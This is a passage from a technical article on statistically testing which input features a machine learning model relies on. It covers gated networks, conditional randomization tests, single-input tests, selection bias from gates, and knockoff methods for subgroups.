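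The gates were clearly wrong to give total signal power a low score. A network retrained without it reached an R² of only about 0.58. The gated networks did much better, so they must have used total power. They could do so because the weights were soft, and a later layer can undo a weight of 0.2 by multiplying the result by five. The training objective also had no penalty for keeping features, so training did not push the gate to give low weights to statistics it could do without.

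The study is weaker evidence about gates with hard masks, because rescaling cannot recover a value that a hard mask has set to zero. It also compared only averages over recordings, so it doesn't show whether the weights tracked importance within a single recording.

Multiplying the weights by feature size accounts for part of the negative correlation, since the weights alone gave correlations of −0.30 and −0.21. This multiplication may have penalized total power, because a standardized statistic with a few extreme values has a low average size. The softmax ranking is also less definite than it looks, because its top five scores all lay between 0.123 and 0.132. But total power is not the only source of the disagreement, since the correlation was still −0.41 for both gates when it was left out.

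Removing a statistic and retraining is a questionable way to measure reliance on any of the seven except total power. Total power is the only one that changes when a recording's amplitude doubles, so no other statistic can replace it directly. Dominant frequency, spectral slope and Hjorth mobility all describe how fast the signal varies, so a retrained network can use one in place of another. The gated networks may therefore have relied heavily on dominant frequency even though removing it worsened performance by only 0.012. Deshmukh and colleagues report 90 training runs, which is enough for three gate configurations and seven ablations of a single configuration, probably the one without a gate. Changing each statistic in the trained gated networks would have tested their reliance on it directly.

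All the recordings were simulated, and Deshmukh and colleagues leave open whether the disagreement would persist on real recordings. They recommend checking learned weights against a measure such as retraining before reporting the weights as importance.

### Redrawing a feature given the others

Swapping a feature's values between random people can create impossible patients, such as a small child with an adult's weight. The conditional randomization test, which Emmanuel Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this by drawing each new value from the feature's distribution given that patient's other features. Its null hypothesis is that the feature adds no information about the outcome once the others are known, so it tests the world claim.

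The analyst first computes a statistic T₀ from the real data, for example the accuracy of a frozen gated model on new patients. The analyst then redraws the whole column for feature j, runs the model again, and repeats this B times to get T₁ to T_B. The p-value is

p = ( 1 + the number of redraws with T_b ≥ T₀ ) / ( B + 1 )

Suppose the model is right for 81% of patients when given their real tumour sizes, and one of 19 redrawn columns gives 81% or more. The p-value is (1 + 1)/20, or 0.10. If no redraw did as well, it would be 0.05, the lowest possible value with 19 redraws. The test is valid because, under the null hypothesis, the real column is interchangeable with the redrawn ones, so the accuracy it gives is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty.

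If the whole model ignores the feature, every redraw gives the same accuracy and the p-value is 1. A small p-value is therefore evidence both that the outcome depends on the feature and that the model uses it, but a large one rules out neither. In the height example, redrawing centimetres given inches always gives the same number, so the p-value is 1. This agrees with the result from retraining but not with the result from random swapping.

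The test makes no assumption about how the outcome depends on the features, but the analyst must know the distribution of feature j given the others. The review *Multiple testing* (2026) notes that this is realistic when the researchers control the features or have a great deal of unlabelled data. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate the distribution. *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) shows that the false-alarm rate can then exceed 5%, but only by an amount limited by the error in that estimate.

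A bad estimate can make the test give false alarms. Suppose the outcome is tumour size plus noise of equal variance, and the number of affected lymph nodes has a correlation of 0.5 with tumour size but no effect of its own. If the analyst redraws the node counts without regard to tumour size, the redrawn counts are unrelated to the outcome, but the real ones have a correlation of 0.35 with it. With 200 patients, that correlation is about five standard errors from zero, so a test based on it would almost always give a false alarm.

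Several recent methods apply these ideas to trained models.

- *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) includes a simple recipe. The analyst predicts feature j from the others, shuffles the prediction errors among patients, adds them back to make new values, and compares each patient's loss before and after.
- *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) learns the feature distribution with ensembles of decision trees. Its false-alarm rate was 5% in simulations, but rose slightly above that when the trees were too shallow.
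- *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (2026) uses TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, which removes the need for retraining.

An analyst who keeps the model fixed must test it on new patients. The model has fitted noise in its training data, so a test on that data would be biased towards the real values over redrawn ones.

### Tests for one input

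In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey use the same p-value formula to test whether a model's output for a single input is surprising. The analyst redraws one or more features many times while keeping the others at their observed values. The null hypothesis is that the real output comes from the same distribution as the outputs produced by these redraws.

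The café shows how this differs from reliance. For the cold day's sales, the model predicts $320 at the actual 19°C and $250 at 20°C or above. Suppose that 90 of 99 temperatures redrawn given those sales are below 20°C. These 90 give $320 again, so the p-value is (1 + 90)/100, or 0.91. In a mountain resort where people order hot chocolate on warm days too, only two of the 99 redraws might be below 20°C, and the p-value would then be 0.03. The model, input and prediction are the same in both places, and the prediction relies on temperature in both.

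If the analyst redraws a feature from its true distribution given the others, the observed value is another draw from that same distribution. Over many inputs, a 5% test will reject at most 5% of the time, even for the feature the model relies on most. The test has power only when the replacements come from a different distribution. In the simulations by Burns and colleagues, the values that counted as interesting came from a normal distribution with mean 4, and the replacements for independent features came from one with mean 0.

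The target false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, was 20%. With a neural network, the rate was about 14%, and the test found 98% of the important features when the features were independent and 72% when they were correlated. With a discontinuous model and correlated features, the test found none of the important features.

Replacements also have to be realistic. To explain why a network classified an image as an airship, Burns and colleagues used another network to fill in a patch of sky. The result was unrealistic enough to lower the predicted probability of "airship" from 0.970 to 0.811, and a faster version of their test marked the sky as important.

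To test feature j, *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) lets the analyst hold any subset C of the other features at their observed values and redraw the rest. The analyst runs the model on two sets of these inputs, one with j at its observed value and one with j redrawn. The null hypothesis is that the outputs have the same distribution in both sets. The test statistic summarizes the outputs from L redrawn inputs, for example by taking their mean.

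If C contains all the other features, this null hypothesis is true only when no plausible value of feature j would change the output. That is close to the single-input claim. With L = 1, the test is the one by Burns and colleagues, and the café's p-value is 0.91. With L = 100, the analyst compares $320 with averages of 100 outputs, which are about $313. An average can reach $320 only if all 100 redrawn temperatures are below 20°C, and the probability of that is about 0.00003. The p-value is therefore almost certain to be 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 comparisons. A large L makes the test sensitive to reliance, but also to effects too small to matter. The test is also one-sided, so it does not detect a temperature that lowers the prediction unless the analyst reverses the sign of the output.

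The choice of C matters when features are correlated. Suppose the model uses height in centimetres but not height in inches. If C includes inches, redrawing the centimetres never changes them, so the test rates centimetres as unimportant. If C is empty, holding a tall patient's inches at their observed value also fixes the centimetres, so the test can rate inches as important even though the model does not use them. A significant result is evidence of reliance only if C contains every feature that could stand in for the one being tested.

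Teneggi and colleagues also relate their p-values to the Shapley values of a single prediction. For a model with outputs between zero and one, a feature with Shapley value φ has an expected overall p-value of at most about 2(1 − φ). In their example, a patient's age, blood pressure, weight and height have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20. Even for weight, which has the largest value, the limit is 1.3, and this is uninformative because p-values never exceed 1. Typical Shapley values are therefore too small to indicate significance by themselves.

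Learning the distribution of 100,000 pixels takes a lot of computation. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) instead tests whether a prediction depends on a small number of concepts in an image. The distribution of these concepts needs a much simpler model.

### When the gate chose the feature to test

A gate chooses features for an input using the same values the analyst then tests. Whether this invalidates the test depends on which quantity the analyst treats as random when computing the p-value.

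The guarantee of Teneggi and colleagues remains valid when a gate chooses the features, because it holds for each input separately and the only randomness is in the redraws, which the analyst makes after the gate has chosen. An analyst who tests several kept features still has to correct for multiple tests.

The guarantee of Burns and colleagues does not generally hold when a gate chooses the features, because their null hypothesis treats the observed value as a random draw. They argue that hypothesis testing avoids the upward bias from picking the features with the largest effects. The following new calculation shows that a gate can reintroduce this bias. Suppose feature 7 is standard normal and independent of the others. The gate keeps it when its absolute value exceeds 1, and the model then outputs that absolute value. Otherwise the model outputs zero.

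Every observed value is an ordinary draw, so every rejection is a false alarm. The test rejects when the absolute value exceeds 1.96, which happens for 5% of inputs. The gate keeps feature 7 for only 32% of inputs, and those include all the rejections, so if the analyst tests feature 7 only when the gate keeps it, 16% of the tests are false alarms.

The remedy is to run the gate on each redrawn input and discard the redraws for which it no longer keeps feature 7. The real value is then interchangeable with the remaining draws. The threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.41, and the false-alarm rate returns to 5%. *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2024) uses the same principle for experiments in which interim results influence later decisions, conditioning on the statistics used to make those decisions. Yanagi (2026), in *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference*,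 applies it when researchers first test whether one person's treatment affects other people and then choose their next hypothesis based on the result. For a frozen gate, the correction requires only some extra runs.

However, discarding redraws can hide a feature's effect on the prediction when that effect comes through the gate. One of the café's possible gates kept temperature on warm days and dropped it on cold ones. On a warm day, the analyst would discard every redraw below 20°C. The remaining redraws would all give the same prediction, so the p-value would be 1, even though a colder day would get a different prediction.

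No correction is needed if the gate's decision to keep a feature depends only on other variables. In the Beijing property model, location alone determines whether the model uses the elevator feature, so redrawing that feature never changes the mask. A gate without leakage may still need a correction, because its choice can depend on the values of the features it keeps.

The conditional randomization test for labels has a similar problem if an analyst picks the genes with the highest average masks among 100 patients and tests them on the same patients. Unlike an ordinary regression on those genes, the test holds the outcomes fixed and treats the tested gene's activity as random. Even a frozen gate uses that activity to compute the masks, so the choice of genes depends on the data the test treats as random. The analyst should choose the genes using other patients or discard redraws that would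 lead to a different choice.

### Knockoffs for parts of the population

Tests on groups of patients can support claims about where a feature matters to the outcome. Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features, made without using the labels. Swapping any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of the inputs unchanged, so constructing the copies again requires knowing that distribution. The analyst then scores the importance of every feature and copy, and subtracts the score of feature j's copy from the score of feature j to get W_j.

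If feature j adds nothing to the others, W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative differences therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are false. For a target false discovery rate q, the procedure selects all features with W_j at or above the smallest threshold t for which

( 1 + the number of W_j ≤ −t ) / ( the number of W_j ≥ t ) ≤ q

*Discovering Conditionally Salient Features with Statistical Guarantees* (Gimenez and Zou, 2019) applies this to separate regions of the input space. A false discovery in a region is a selected feature that is a local null for the outcome there. The method makes knockoffs for the whole dataset and then uses a row in a region only if both the original input and its knockoff lie there. If only the original had to lie in the region, originals and knockoffs would no longer be interchangeable. Discarding redraws that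 change the gate's choice serves the same purpose.

In simulations with 200 features, some of them switch features, Gimenez and Zou's method kept the local false discovery rate near its 20% target in up to four regions. A search across the whole population did not, because many of the features it found were irrelevant in any one region. But the method's formula requires at least 1/q selections, where q is the target rate, so with a 20% target it reports either no features in a region or at least five. This makes it poorly suited to confirming a gate that keeps two or three features in each cell.

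Those simulations used the true regions. Gimenez and Zou also give a method for finding switch features from the data, but it uses the same labels as the test. Their proof treats the regions as given, although they say the guarantee holds however the regions are chosen. *Searching for local associations while controlling the false discovery rate* (Gablenz, Sesia and colleagues, 2024) found that learning and testing subgroups on the same data pushed the false discovery rate above its target.

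One method hides part of the data while it learns the subgroups. For each person and each feature, a coin toss determines whether the real value and its knockoff trade places. An algorithm learns the subgroups from this "cloaked" dataset, which includes the labels, without access to the coin tosses. If a feature is irrelevant within a subgroup, the cloaked data do not reveal which of its values are real, so that information can still be used for a valid test. The guarantee holds conditional on the learned subgroups.

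Gablenz and colleagues tested the method on 20 features, ten of which affected the outcome, each typically in about a quarter of the population. The method controlled the false discovery rate at the 10% target and made more discoveries than splitting the rows did. It applies one threshold to all features and subgroups, so the minimum of ten selections at this target applies to the whole analysis, not to each subgroup.

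The method could test a gate like the one used for Beijing property prices, although Gablenz and colleagues did not try this. A developer would train the gate on cloaked data. Each feature's subgroup would then be the contexts in which the gate keeps that feature. The gate could take only the context variables as input, because the features under test cannot be used to define the subgroups. About half of the values in the cloaked columns are synthetic, so the gate would be trained on noisier data and might differ from the gate in use.

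A significant result would show that the outcome depends on the feature for at least some people in the subgroup. Gablenz and colleagues define a separate hypothesis for each individual but call these "impractical to test" without further assumptions because each concerns a single data point.
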